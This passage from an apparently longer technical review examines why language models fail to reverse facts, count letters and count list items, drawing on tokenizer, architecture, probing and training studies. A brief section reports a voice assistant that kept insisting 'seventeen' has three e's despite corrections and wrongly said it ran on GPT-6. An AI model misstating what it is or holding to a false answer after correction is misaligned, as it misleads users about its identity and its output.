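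This agrees with Jeon and colleagues' analysis, in which the network represents how strongly A supports B and how strongly B supports A as separate numbers. Left-to-right training on "A is B" increases only the first, while masked training increases both. A model trained to make both predictions can therefore answer reversed questions without a unified representation of the fact.

The reverse is also true. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept the usual objective and added no reversed facts. They paired 100 couples at random and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on three kinds of sentence:

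- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

None of these trains the model to produce Alice after the name Bob, and the last two contain no new information about anyone. Yet the model then correctly answered nearly 50% of questions such as "The wife of Bob is?", compared with none when it had seen only that Alice's husband is Bob. If the network learns to represent "Alice's husband" much as it represents "Bob", what it learned about the wife of "Alice's husband" also carries over to Bob.

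The remedy failed when the researchers replaced the second sentence with "The name of Alice is Alice", and the model sometimes learned to copy the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. But the remedy's success in other cases refutes the claim that left-to-right models can't reverse a fact unless their training data includes the reversed version.

The two accounts are therefore compatible. Because of the loss, a model isn't directly trained to predict A from B, and because of its representations, training in the other direction doesn't carry over. Changing either the loss or the representations can be enough to overcome the reversal curse.

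Next-token prediction may also contribute to the representational problem, because it makes the network spell out names token by token. Wang and Sun's networks succeeded when they predicted whole entities. Ma and colleagues' model reversed nearly all the facts when each name was a single token, about half when names had two tokens, and 10% when they had three. Longer names leave more room for mistakes, but the order of prediction alone doesn't explain such a steep drop.

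## Counting letters in a word

Splitting names into tokens makes facts harder to reverse. Tokenization is also the usual explanation for a better-known failure, the inability of many language models in 2024 to count the r's in "strawberry". According to this explanation, the models failed because they received the word as tokens rather than as individual letters.

### What the model receives

According to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into the tokens "st", "raw" and "berry". The network receives an index number for each token, not the text itself, and uses that number to look up a learned list of values. The index for "berry" doesn't indicate that the token contains two r's.

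To answer in one step, the network must have learned how many r's each token contains, and it must add them up:

r("strawberry") = r("st") + r("raw") + r("berry") = 0 + 1 + 2 = 3

Boman points out that the letter counts of a word's tokens add up to the counts for the whole word. A model could therefore store the counts for all its tokens in a finite table. GPT-4o has about 200,000 tokens, so a table for 26 letters would need about 5.2 million small numbers, which is not much for a network with billions of weights. However, the model may not learn this table in training.

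### Changing the tokens

In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to count the r's in each of 7,790 English words. It got 1,188 wrong, or 15.25%. They attribute the errors to the tokenizer, but the error rate alone is not enough to establish the cause.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, came closer to a test by changing the tokens. They generated random strings of a's and b's and had GPT-4o mini count one of the letters. In a plain string, the tokenizer merges several letters into each token. Separators break up these merges, and with enough punctuation every letter gets a token of its own. These are the scores for counting a's, with the model either answering directly or keeping a written running count:

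| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces between letters | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| One token per letter | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

The format made a large difference when models kept a running count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved on the longer strings, from 50.6% to 87.3%. The reasoning model o1 got only 50% of the plain strings of that length right, so a long chain of thought did not fully make up for the merged letters.

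The improvement from adding separators is good evidence that tokens matter. Uzan and Pinter (2025) object in *CharBench* that separators also make the text longer and less familiar, but those changes would normally hurt performance, so they can't easily explain the improvement. However, separators may also help a model keep track of its place in the list of letters, which would improve its counting whether or not it knew how its tokens were spelled.

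When the model answered directly, separating the letters hardly helped with long strings. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the Transformer's fixed number of layers, which places it in a class of shallow circuits called TC⁰. They mistakenly say that such circuits can't do simple arithmetic such as addition. TC⁰ circuits contain threshold gates, and a single layer of these gates can check simultaneously whether a string has at least one r, at least two, and so on. Being in TC⁰ therefore doesn't rule out counting, though a trained network may not have learned to do it.

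### Models that can spell but miscount

The models in McCoy and colleagues' cipher experiments could identify the letters in their tokens, so the tokenizer does not hide the letters completely. But some models spell better than others. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that LLaMA3-8B could spell 94% of the tokens in its test and Amber-6.7B only 59%. The models rarely got a token's first letter wrong but made more mistakes on later letters.

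Some older results suggest that poor spelling isn't specific to next-token prediction. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) describes a test in which RoBERTa, which learned to fill in hidden tokens, could spell a little over a third of the words. CharacterBERT, which builds its representation of each word from the letters, was not notably better. Both models are very small by current standards, so these results are only weak evidence against blaming either the training objective or the tokenizer alone.

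Spelling a word is easier for a language model than counting its letters in one step. A model that writes out the spelling runs the network again for each letter and can use the letters it has already written. To count directly, it has to retrieve all the letters and add them up before it writes anything.

Fu and colleagues asked eight models to count how many times each letter occurs in each of 10,000 words, without giving any explanation. GPT-4o made at least one mistake in 17% of the words, and most of the other models failed on more than half. The models rarely listed letters that weren't in the word, and most of their errors involved letters that occurred more than once.

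A model may miscount letters because it has learned that "berry" contains an r but not that it contains two. If so, errors should be more common when both copies of a letter are in the same token than when they are in different tokens. Fu and colleagues found similar error rates in the two cases and concluded that tokenization is not the main problem. But similar rates don't rule out tokenization as the main problem, because a model could be bad at both detecting double letters within a token and adding counts across tokens.

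Uzan and Pinter looked for a link between tokens and errors on a larger scale, using 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. Across seven models, counting a letter correctly had a correlation of only −0.05 with the number of tokens in the string, compared with −0.21 with the string's length and −0.31 with the number of times the letter appeared. But the letters are just as hidden in a string of one token as in a string of three, so one might expect a weak correlation with the number of tokens even if tokenization caused most of the errors.

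Tokenization mattered more when the models had to locate a letter than when they had to count letters. They did worse at finding the position of a letter's first occurrence when the letter was inside a longer token (a correlation of −0.23). Their accuracy averaged 44% on this task, compared with 77% on counting. The models seem to have learned which letters a token contains better than they learned the order of those letters.

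### The right count inside the network

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of twelve open models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The correct answers were evenly divided between 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score 33%, and most of the models did little better. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

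The researchers then trained linear probes to read the count of a given letter from the activations, and tested them on words not used in training. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model went on to give a wrong answer. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, probe accuracy fell below 80% in the one model they report.

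Datta and colleagues applied the network's output step to its earlier layers to see where the answer went wrong. This shows roughly what the network would have answered if it had stopped at each layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last two layers widened the gap between the wrong answer and the right one by about 20 percentage points. They conclude that the models work out the right count and then suppress it in favour of a more probable answer.

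The first half of this conclusion has better support than the second, but the probe results don't establish that the network itself has counted the letters. A probe adds up activations using its own weights, so if a network had encoded the letters of "apple" separately and never counted them, the probe could do the counting. The results do show that the spelling is available inside the network, which is enough to refute the claim that tokenization removes it.

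One piece of evidence for suppression is the widening gap, but the researchers measured it only on prompts that the model got wrong. The wrong answer had to be ahead by the last layer on those prompts, so the gap would probably have widened somewhat wherever the mistake began. They also found an attention head in Qwen's final layer that made the right answer less likely when they copied in its activations from a correctly answered prompt. This is more direct evidence of suppression, but only for one component. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) finds a similar mismatch between the encoded count and the answer when models count repeated items in a list.

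The twelve models included six with instruction tuning and six without. Both groups failed, so instruction tuning did not cause the problem. It mostly changed which wrong answers the models gave, and many switched between 1 and 2.

### How much practice the training text provides

Next-token training does little to teach a model to count letters. Writers rarely state how many p's there are in "apple", so a model that can't count them scores almost as well overall. Training encourages learning to spell somewhat more, because the same word can appear as different tokens, for example when it is capitalized or mistyped, and a model predicts better if it treats these versions alike. Uzan and Pinter cite earlier work that attributes models' knowledge of spelling to this variation.

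If lack of practice is the problem, some practice should fix it. Conde and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a second set of 7,790 words, each with its number of r's. They did the same for a and m, and tested every version on all three letters:

| Model | Errors counting r | Errors counting a | Errors counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Fine-tuned on r | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
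| Fine-tuned on a | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Fine-tuned on m | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

The tokenizer and the architecture were the same throughout, and fine-tuning of this kind normally uses the next-token loss, so none of these three can make accurate counting impossible. The original model lacked suitable training data.

In the last column, training on r's cut the errors on m's from nearly 12% to under 2%, although the examples contained no information about m's. GPT-4o must already have encoded something about where the m's were and learned to make better use of it. Some of the improvement could also come from learning which counts are common, but the researchers don't break down the errors by the true count, so it's unclear how much. They also have no explanation for why training on r's or m's didn't reduce the errors on a's.

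### Common answers and common letters

Next-token training could also bias a model towards common counts. Most letters in a word occur only once, and Datta and colleagues suggest that this is why Qwen nearly always answered 1. The Bayesian account of the cipher errors would also apply here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three r's in "strawberry" are four times as likely as two given what a network knows about its tokens, but that 2 is ten times as common as 3 as an answer. The odds of 3 against 2 are then 4 × 1/10 = 0.4, so the network wrongly answers 2.

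When the models in Fu and colleagues' study miscounted a letter that occurred two or three times, their answers were mostly too low, which fits a bias towards common counts. But a model that sometimes overlooked a letter would also count too low. If it missed each r 10% of the time, it would count three r's correctly only 73% of the time. Overlooked letters can't explain why Qwen gave the same answer to almost everything, and Llama's answers were spread evenly, which doesn't fit a bias towards common counts. It's also unclear which counts are common in text about spelling, since people may be more likely to ask about words with repeated letters, like "strawberry".

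Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini counted a rare letter better than a common one when it kept a running count. One might expect the opposite, because common letters appear more often in training text. The test used random strings of e's and z's. E is the most common letter in English and makes up 12.7% of text, while z makes up 0.07%. The model was better at counting z's in every format and at every length. On long strings with spaces, it got 29.5% right for z and 16.0% for e. Results were similar for strings made from four letters, with higher accuracy for z and b than for r and e.

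Models counted rare letters more accurately in some settings but not in all. When GPT-4o mini answered directly, it was better at counting e's in the longest strings, in all four formats. Qwen Turbo was also slightly better at counting the common letter a than b in the longest strings.

This is evidence against the idea that models do better with whatever is common in their training text. It isn't evidence against a bias towards common answers, because the strings contained about as many z's as e's, so the correct answers were about equally probable for both letters. McCoy and colleagues likewise found that the probability of the input had inconsistent and mostly small effects on counting. Zhang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the representations of common letters carry more information about other things, which interferes with counting.

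Models also made more mistakes with common letters in the real words that Fu and colleagues tested, but for a different reason. Common letters are more likely to occur several times in the same word.

### The "seventeen" videos and current models

On July 8, 2026, the day OpenAI released its voice model GPT-Live-1, a content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's there are in "seventeen", which has four. It answered two, according to *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* (Dellinger, 2026). In a second video, from September, it answered three.

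Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User*, describes the rest of the September conversation. The assistant spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, and still said it had three e's. It repeated that answer each time Husk corrected it. It also said it was running on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee replied that voice mode still used the older GPT-Live-1. That model can pass a question to a more powerful one but didn't in this case, so the video is not a test of GPT-6.

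The tokenizer doesn't explain the repeated mistake well, because by then the assistant had produced every letter separately. Its earlier answer may have made another "three" the likeliest continuation, much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet stuck to its plan of several river crossings. Post-training could also have made it too unlikely to change its answer. Two short videos aren't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

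All the experiments described here used models released by the end of 2024, and there appears to be no comparable public test of the leading text models of late 2026. Such a test would show whether a network can count letters directly only if it stopped the models from numbering the letters in a chain of thought or running a one-line program.

Boman proposes a cleaner way to test the tokenizer account. With an open model, researchers can feed in different token sequences that spell the same text, without adding spaces or commas. For example, they can enter "strawberry" as "st", "raw", "berry" or as ten single letters. He also recommends including invented words, which a model can't have memorised, and balancing the lengths and correct counts. He has not yet published results.

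## Counting the items in a list

A tokenizer groups the letters of "strawberry" into larger pieces, so a model does not receive each letter separately. In a list such as "apple banana cherry", each word is usually its own token, yet several models have miscounted lists of about a dozen common words.

With the tokenizer mostly ruled out as a cause, the main alternative explanation to the training objective is the architecture. Some of the strongest claims about what Transformers can't do concern counting, so counting list items is a good test of how much the architecture explains.

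### Why an average loses the count

A Transformer passes information between tokens through attention. At each position, an attention head gives a weight αⱼ to every token so far. The weights add up to 1, and the head outputs a weighted average:

z = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Here vⱼ is a vector that the head computes from token j. If every item is "apple" and position has no effect, these vectors are identical, so their average is the same for three apples as for thirty. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that writing a list out twice doubles every count but leaves every average unchanged, because an average depends on the proportions of the items and not on their total number.

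*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that a Transformer can't count if it has no information about position and every token can attend to every other. The proof doesn't apply to language models, because they have positional information and their tokens can't attend to later ones.

Language models can recover the count from their attention weights. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over n items and the bracket that opens the list. The bracket gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), which is 0.25 for three items and 0.083 for eleven, and a later part of the network can convert that weight back into a number. Longer lists require more precision. The weights for eleven and twelve items differ by about 8%, but those for 300 and 301 items differ by only 0.3%. Developers often run models in bf16, a number format that keeps two or three significant digits and can't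 reliably store such a small difference.

### Long lists that become indistinguishable

Barbero and colleagues prove this for networks with positional information. They compare a list with the same list plus one more copy of its last token. A model predicts the next token from its final activations at the last position. As the list grows, the extra copy changes the attention weights less and less, and the activations for the two lists become arbitrarily close. Because a computer stores them with finite precision, they eventually become identical. The model then gives both lists the same count, so at least one answer is wrong.

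The theorem assumes that the two lists end in the same token and that information about position fades to nothing with distance. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that RoPE, the usual method of encoding position, may not always meet the second assumption. They still found the effect in a trained model, Google's Gemma 7B. When they asked it to count a string of 1s, adding another 1 made almost no difference to its activations once the string was about 50 digits long. With varied digits, this happened only in longer strings. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the activations distinct.

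When asked for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero, Gemini 1.5, a much larger model, began to answer "one" once the string reached about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first.

The theorem doesn't cover this task, because the strings the model confuses end in different digits. Barbero and colleagues attribute the result to the number of routes information can take. With two rounds of attention, information from a token can reach the last position through any token in between. In a 300-digit string, that gives the first digit 300 routes and the last digit one. Their formula sets an upper limit on each token's influence, but it doesn't show that the last digit's influence is too small, because a head can put nearly all its weight on one token. A hint that the answer wasn't necessarily a 1 helped Gemini considerably, so the architecture could carry the zero at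 that length, but the model didn't use it when given the original prompt.

In the counting tests, Gemini had to add up a row of ones, count the ones in a string, or count how often a word appeared in a sentence. Its errors grew quickly as the inputs got longer. Its most common answer by far was 100, and on strings made only of ones it was more accurate when the total was near 100. Barbero and colleagues suggest that it was estimating the total instead of counting. Indistinguishable activations would explain why it had to estimate, but not why its answer was so often 100.

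### A separate direction for every token

Yehudai and colleagues study a slightly different problem, in which a model has to count one particular token among others. In "a a b b a c c d a", for example, there are four a's. If each token's vector points along its own axis, the average of the nine vectors is

(4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9)

and multiplying by the length gives every count at once. This works when the vectors have at least as many dimensions, d, as there are tokens in the vocabulary, m.

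Real models have far fewer dimensions than tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has 4,096 dimensions and about 152,000 tokens, so the directions have to overlap, and each token adds a little to the apparent count of others. Yehudai and colleagues prove that once the vocabulary is at least twice the number of dimensions, this method's error can grow with the square root of the list's length.

Another way to count the copies of one token is for an attention head to attend only to them. Each of the c copies then gets a weight of 1/c, which the next part of the layer can turn into c. This method needs very few dimensions, but that part of the layer has to grow in proportion to the length of the longest list.

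Their proof that a one-layer network cannot succeed concerns a harder task, finding how often the most frequent token occurs. Suppose the first half of a list contains one set of tokens and the second half another, with no repeats within either half. The highest count is 2 if the sets share a token and 1 if they don't. To tell the difference, the network has to carry information about the whole first half through its attention heads. With h heads and p bits per number, this requires

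d × h × p ≥ constant × min(m, n)

The argument fails for deeper networks, because every position can pass information to the next layer. For those, Yehudai and colleagues prove a bound on K, which measures how sharply the output can respond to a small change in the input:

K ≥ constant × (√n / R) × m^(1/d)

R is the maximum length of a token's vector. They conclude that a large vocabulary forces the weights to grow until exact counting becomes practically unlearnable. However, for a model the size of Qwen3-8B, m^(1/d) is 152,000^(1/4,096), or about 1.003, so the vocabulary adds almost nothing to this bound.

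The effect of vocabulary is clearer in small networks. Yehudai and colleagues trained networks with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions to count tokens. Errors rose with vocabulary size until the networks did no better than guessing the average. Networks with more dimensions reached that point at larger vocabularies, and extra layers and heads also helped. Networks trained on 50-token lists failed badly on longer ones.

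They then tested four language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B became much worse as lists grew, while Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini made far smaller errors. Yehudai and colleagues credit this difference to Qwen's training on code and mathematics and Phi's training on synthetic reasoning problems. They attribute the remaining errors to the architecture. But all four models are Transformers of similar size, so if training explains most of the difference between them, it could also explain some of those errors.

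### Why eleven words should be possible

Neither result implies that a large model must fail on a list of eleven different words. Gemma's activations for repeated digits became hard to tell apart at around 50 digits, and they stay distinguishable for longer when the items vary. In the one-layer bound, d × h × p is about 2 million for Qwen3-8B at 16 bits per number, and the list has only eleven items. The model also doesn't need to keep a separate count for each word in its vocabulary to count a whole list.

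The pattern of errors is further evidence against a simple limit of this kind. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven instruction-tuned open models the same 1,300 lists. The lists had 3 to 15 items and contained common words, rare words, words in other languages or random strings. The models had to answer with a single integer. These are the scores of six of them on common words, with 20 lists at each length:

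| Model | 9 items | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 65% | 100% | 5% | 75% | 25% | 85% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 10% | 50% | 30% | 100% | 5% | 50% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85% | 80% | 95% | 60% | 85% | 60% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15% | 75% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

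Qwen 2.5 32B often answered 12 for both eleven-item and twelve-item lists. If it had failed at eleven because it had run out of precision, it should also have failed at twelve. R1-Distill, a version of the same model that DeepSeek trained to reason before answering, also did much better on some even lengths than on adjacent odd lengths.

Llama and OLMo fit the idea of a limit better, because they failed on nearly all the longer lists of common words and usually answered too low. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy* (Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a limit, arguing that a Transformer builds up its count across successive layers, so a network of fixed depth loses precision on larger counts. Its remedy is to divide a long list into parts and count each part separately. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large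 Language and Vision-Language Models*, by some of the same researchers, reports that representations of number emerge gradually through the layers, with small counts in the lower ones.

Depth may well limit how far a model can count in one pass, but it doesn't explain all of Llama's errors. Llama got 95% of eleven-item lists right when the words were rare, but none when they were common. When the prompt made the models list the items before giving a total, Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma and OLMo all scored at least 97%, so these models can count a dozen items when they write them out. There could still be a depth limit, since listing the items gives a model more steps.

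Tokenization doesn't explain the errors well either. Random strings took about four times as many tokens per item as common words, yet all seven models counted them more accurately. The strings were also more distinctive, which may have helped the models tell them apart, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra tokens.

### Reading the count from the activations

Ait Hou and colleagues also used linear probes to look for the right count inside the models. Each probe takes the activations h at the position where the model is about to answer and calculates

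estimated count = w · h + b

rounded to the nearest whole number. The researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b to part of a separate set of 520 lists of common words and tested the probe on the rest. The first two columns of scores below come from the main test, and the last one comes from the probes.

| Model | Common words | Random strings | Wrong answers where the probe found the true count |
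|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 77% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | 86% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 70% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | 90% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | 96% |

Probes trained on shuffled counts were right only about 7% of the time. When the model answered wrongly, a probe trained to predict its answer was right between 40% and 76% of the time, so the true count was easier to read than the number the model was about to write. This is good evidence that even Llama and OLMo, which failed on nearly all the longer lists, had the information they needed.

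It is weaker evidence that the models had counted. In the example lists that Ait Hou and colleagues give, each common word is one token, so a longer list also ends later in the prompt, and a probe could partly be detecting the position of the last token. The probe for Qwen 2.5 32B, which was trained on lists of up to ten items, also estimated about ten for every list of eleven to fifteen. The network therefore doesn't seem to have a single internal scale that keeps rising with the count.

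A count can also be readable without affecting the answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that the count was readable at every depth in six open models. Altering the activations to shift the count by one item moved the answer in only three of them, by 0.2 to 0.5, and had no effect on the answer in the other three.

### Where the wrong number appears

If the count is available inside the network, something later must keep the model from outputting it. Datta and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about letters. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh looked for where this happens in five small models, using lists such as ten repetitions of "apple". The two larger Qwen models counted them correctly. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14.

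Probes could read the right count throughout almost all of each network. Venkatesh then applied the output step to earlier layers, as Datta and colleagues had done. In the three models that failed, a block about 85% to 93% of the way through the network set the wrong number. In Llama 3.2 1B, that block set the number to 8 whether the list had eight items or fifteen.

Venkatesh describes this as overwriting the correct count, but that description fits the smaller Llama poorly. Before the block acted, the model's leading number was already 12 for every list from eight to fifteen items, so the block replaced one fixed number with another. Removing the block never produced the right answer for lists longer than eight, and for twelve or fifteen items the answer became 16. In the larger Llama, replacing the block's output with its average from lists of different words brought the answer to within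 one of the true count at all six lengths tested. The block clearly affects the answer, but it isn't always the only cause of a wrong count.

Small changes in format also affected whether the models counted correctly. With commas between the words, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B counted ten items correctly. Llama 3.2 1B still failed with commas, but it succeeded when the repeated item was the digit 1 or 0. Changing the format doesn't change a model's architecture, so these failures on ten items don't reflect a fixed architectural limit on counting. The probes are less conclusive, because Venkatesh used only 13 prompts with repeated words, in which the count and the position of the last token always rose together.

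Ait Hou and colleagues found similar late changes in larger models. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the correct second digit was often ahead in the middle layers but fell behind near the end. Reversing the output of one late block and halving its strength corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on long odd-numbered lists in two Qwen models, but only about 6% in Gemma, which also tended to answer odd lengths with even numbers. In a wider test on Qwen 2.5 32B, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. The same kind of error can evidently have different causes in different models, and the block responsible for some errors also helps produce correct answers.

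### From the count to a digit

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, proposes a more specific reason why a readable count might not reach the answer. A language model's output layer has a fixed set of weights uₖ for each token k, and the token's score is

score(k) = uₖ · h

For "3" to get the highest score when there are three items, its output weights have to respond to the part of h that carries the count. In Qwen3-8B and two other models, Garcia compared the direction that a probe uses to read the count with the output weights for number tokens. The cosine between them, which would be 1 if they pointed the same way and 0 if they were perpendicular, was never above 0.032, about what random directions would give.

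Garcia traces this failure to next-token training. Whenever "3" is the next token, training moves the output weights for "3" towards the activations that precede it. Most threes in text appear in dates, ordinals and numbered lists, where the number of items present is irrelevant. So the weights end up responding to those contexts and barely respond to the count.

Two experiments support this. Retraining the weights for the digits 1 to 9 on sums such as "3 + 4 = 7" left them no better aligned with the count, and accuracy fell from 24.5% to 18.0%. Retraining them on counting problems roughly tripled the alignment, measured by cosine, and raised accuracy to 51.5%. More training on digits helped only when the digits were answers to counting problems.

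The output layer is only part of the problem. In Garcia's main test, retraining the nine sets of digit weights raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when it could choose only among the digits. When it could write any token, the retraining lowered its accuracy from 7.2% to zero. Adjusting a small part of the attention mechanism worked much better, raising accuracy in the same setting to 83.1%. The exact size of that gain means little, because the original model's accuracy when writing freely ranged from 0.1% to 38.8%, depending on the prompt and how much it was allowed to write. But the adjustment left the network's design unchanged, so the architecture can count up to nine items in a single pass far better than it did after its original training.

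Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, in *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, also trace errors in counting up to nine to the step that turns activations into tokens.

### Common numbers as answers

Garcia's account explains why a model might not give the right number, but not which wrong number it should give instead. Under McCoy and colleagues' account of next-token prediction, a model that is unsure of the count should favour numbers that are common in text.

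GPT-4's accuracy at counting the words in a list peaked when the right answer was a multiple of ten. Accuracy correlated at 0.84 with how often the correct number occurs in text and at 0.70 with the number's size. These two factors are hard to separate because small numbers are also more common, but the peaks help. A list of 30 words should be harder to count than a list of 29 because it is longer, yet GPT-4 counted it more accurately, and 30 is the more common number.

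The peaks could appear even if GPT-4 counted those lists no better than the others. If it estimated the total and chose a familiar number nearby, it would be right whenever the total was that number. Gemini 1.5 may have done the same when it answered 100. People also round their estimates, so rounding alone isn't distinctive of next-token training.

Some newer results look similar. Gemma 2 27B correctly counted lists of ten common words 75% of the time, but lists of nine or eleven at most 15% of the time. For one eleven-item list, Ait Hou and colleagues made Qwen 2.5 32B begin its answer with "1". It then gave a probability of 88.5% to "2", which would make the answer 12, and 11.1% to another "1", which would make it 11. Ten and a dozen are both familiar quantities, which could make them more likely answers.

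Other models don't fit this pattern. The most frequent wrong answer from both OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.1 70B was 11, which isn't a round number. OLMo's training data is public, so Ait Hou and colleagues could check whether its errors followed the frequency of numbers in a sample of 50,000 documents. Across all list lengths, OLMo's accuracy correlated with frequency at 0.66, but for lists of eight or more items, where it made most of its mistakes, the correlation was −0.12. The overall correlation may exist only because short lists are easier and small numbers are more common.

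This is evidence against a simple preference for common numbers, but it doesn't rule out every version of the explanation. Garcia's retraining experiments suggest that what matters is how often a number appears as the answer to a counting question, while Ait Hou and colleagues counted how often numbers appear in general. Nobody appears to have measured how often they appear as answers to counting questions.

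Post-training also had an effect. On lists of 10 to 15 items, Qwen 2.5 32B was already 47 percentage points more accurate for even lengths than for odd ones before instruction tuning, and the gap widened to 77 points afterwards. Next-token training on Qwen's data was therefore enough to create a gap. OLMo's tendency to answer 11 mostly appeared during post-training. The answer 11 made up 7% of its wrong answers after pretraining, 17% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and 28% in the final model. Ait Hou and colleagues searched the preference data for an excess of 11s in the preferred responses and found none, so the source of this tendency is still unknown.

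Qwen and OLMo were both pretrained to predict the next token, but Qwen ended up biased toward even numbers and OLMo toward 4, 5 and 6. The next-token objective may explain why a model gives a likely answer when the count doesn't reach the output, but which answer is likely depends on the training data and on everything the developers did after pretraining.
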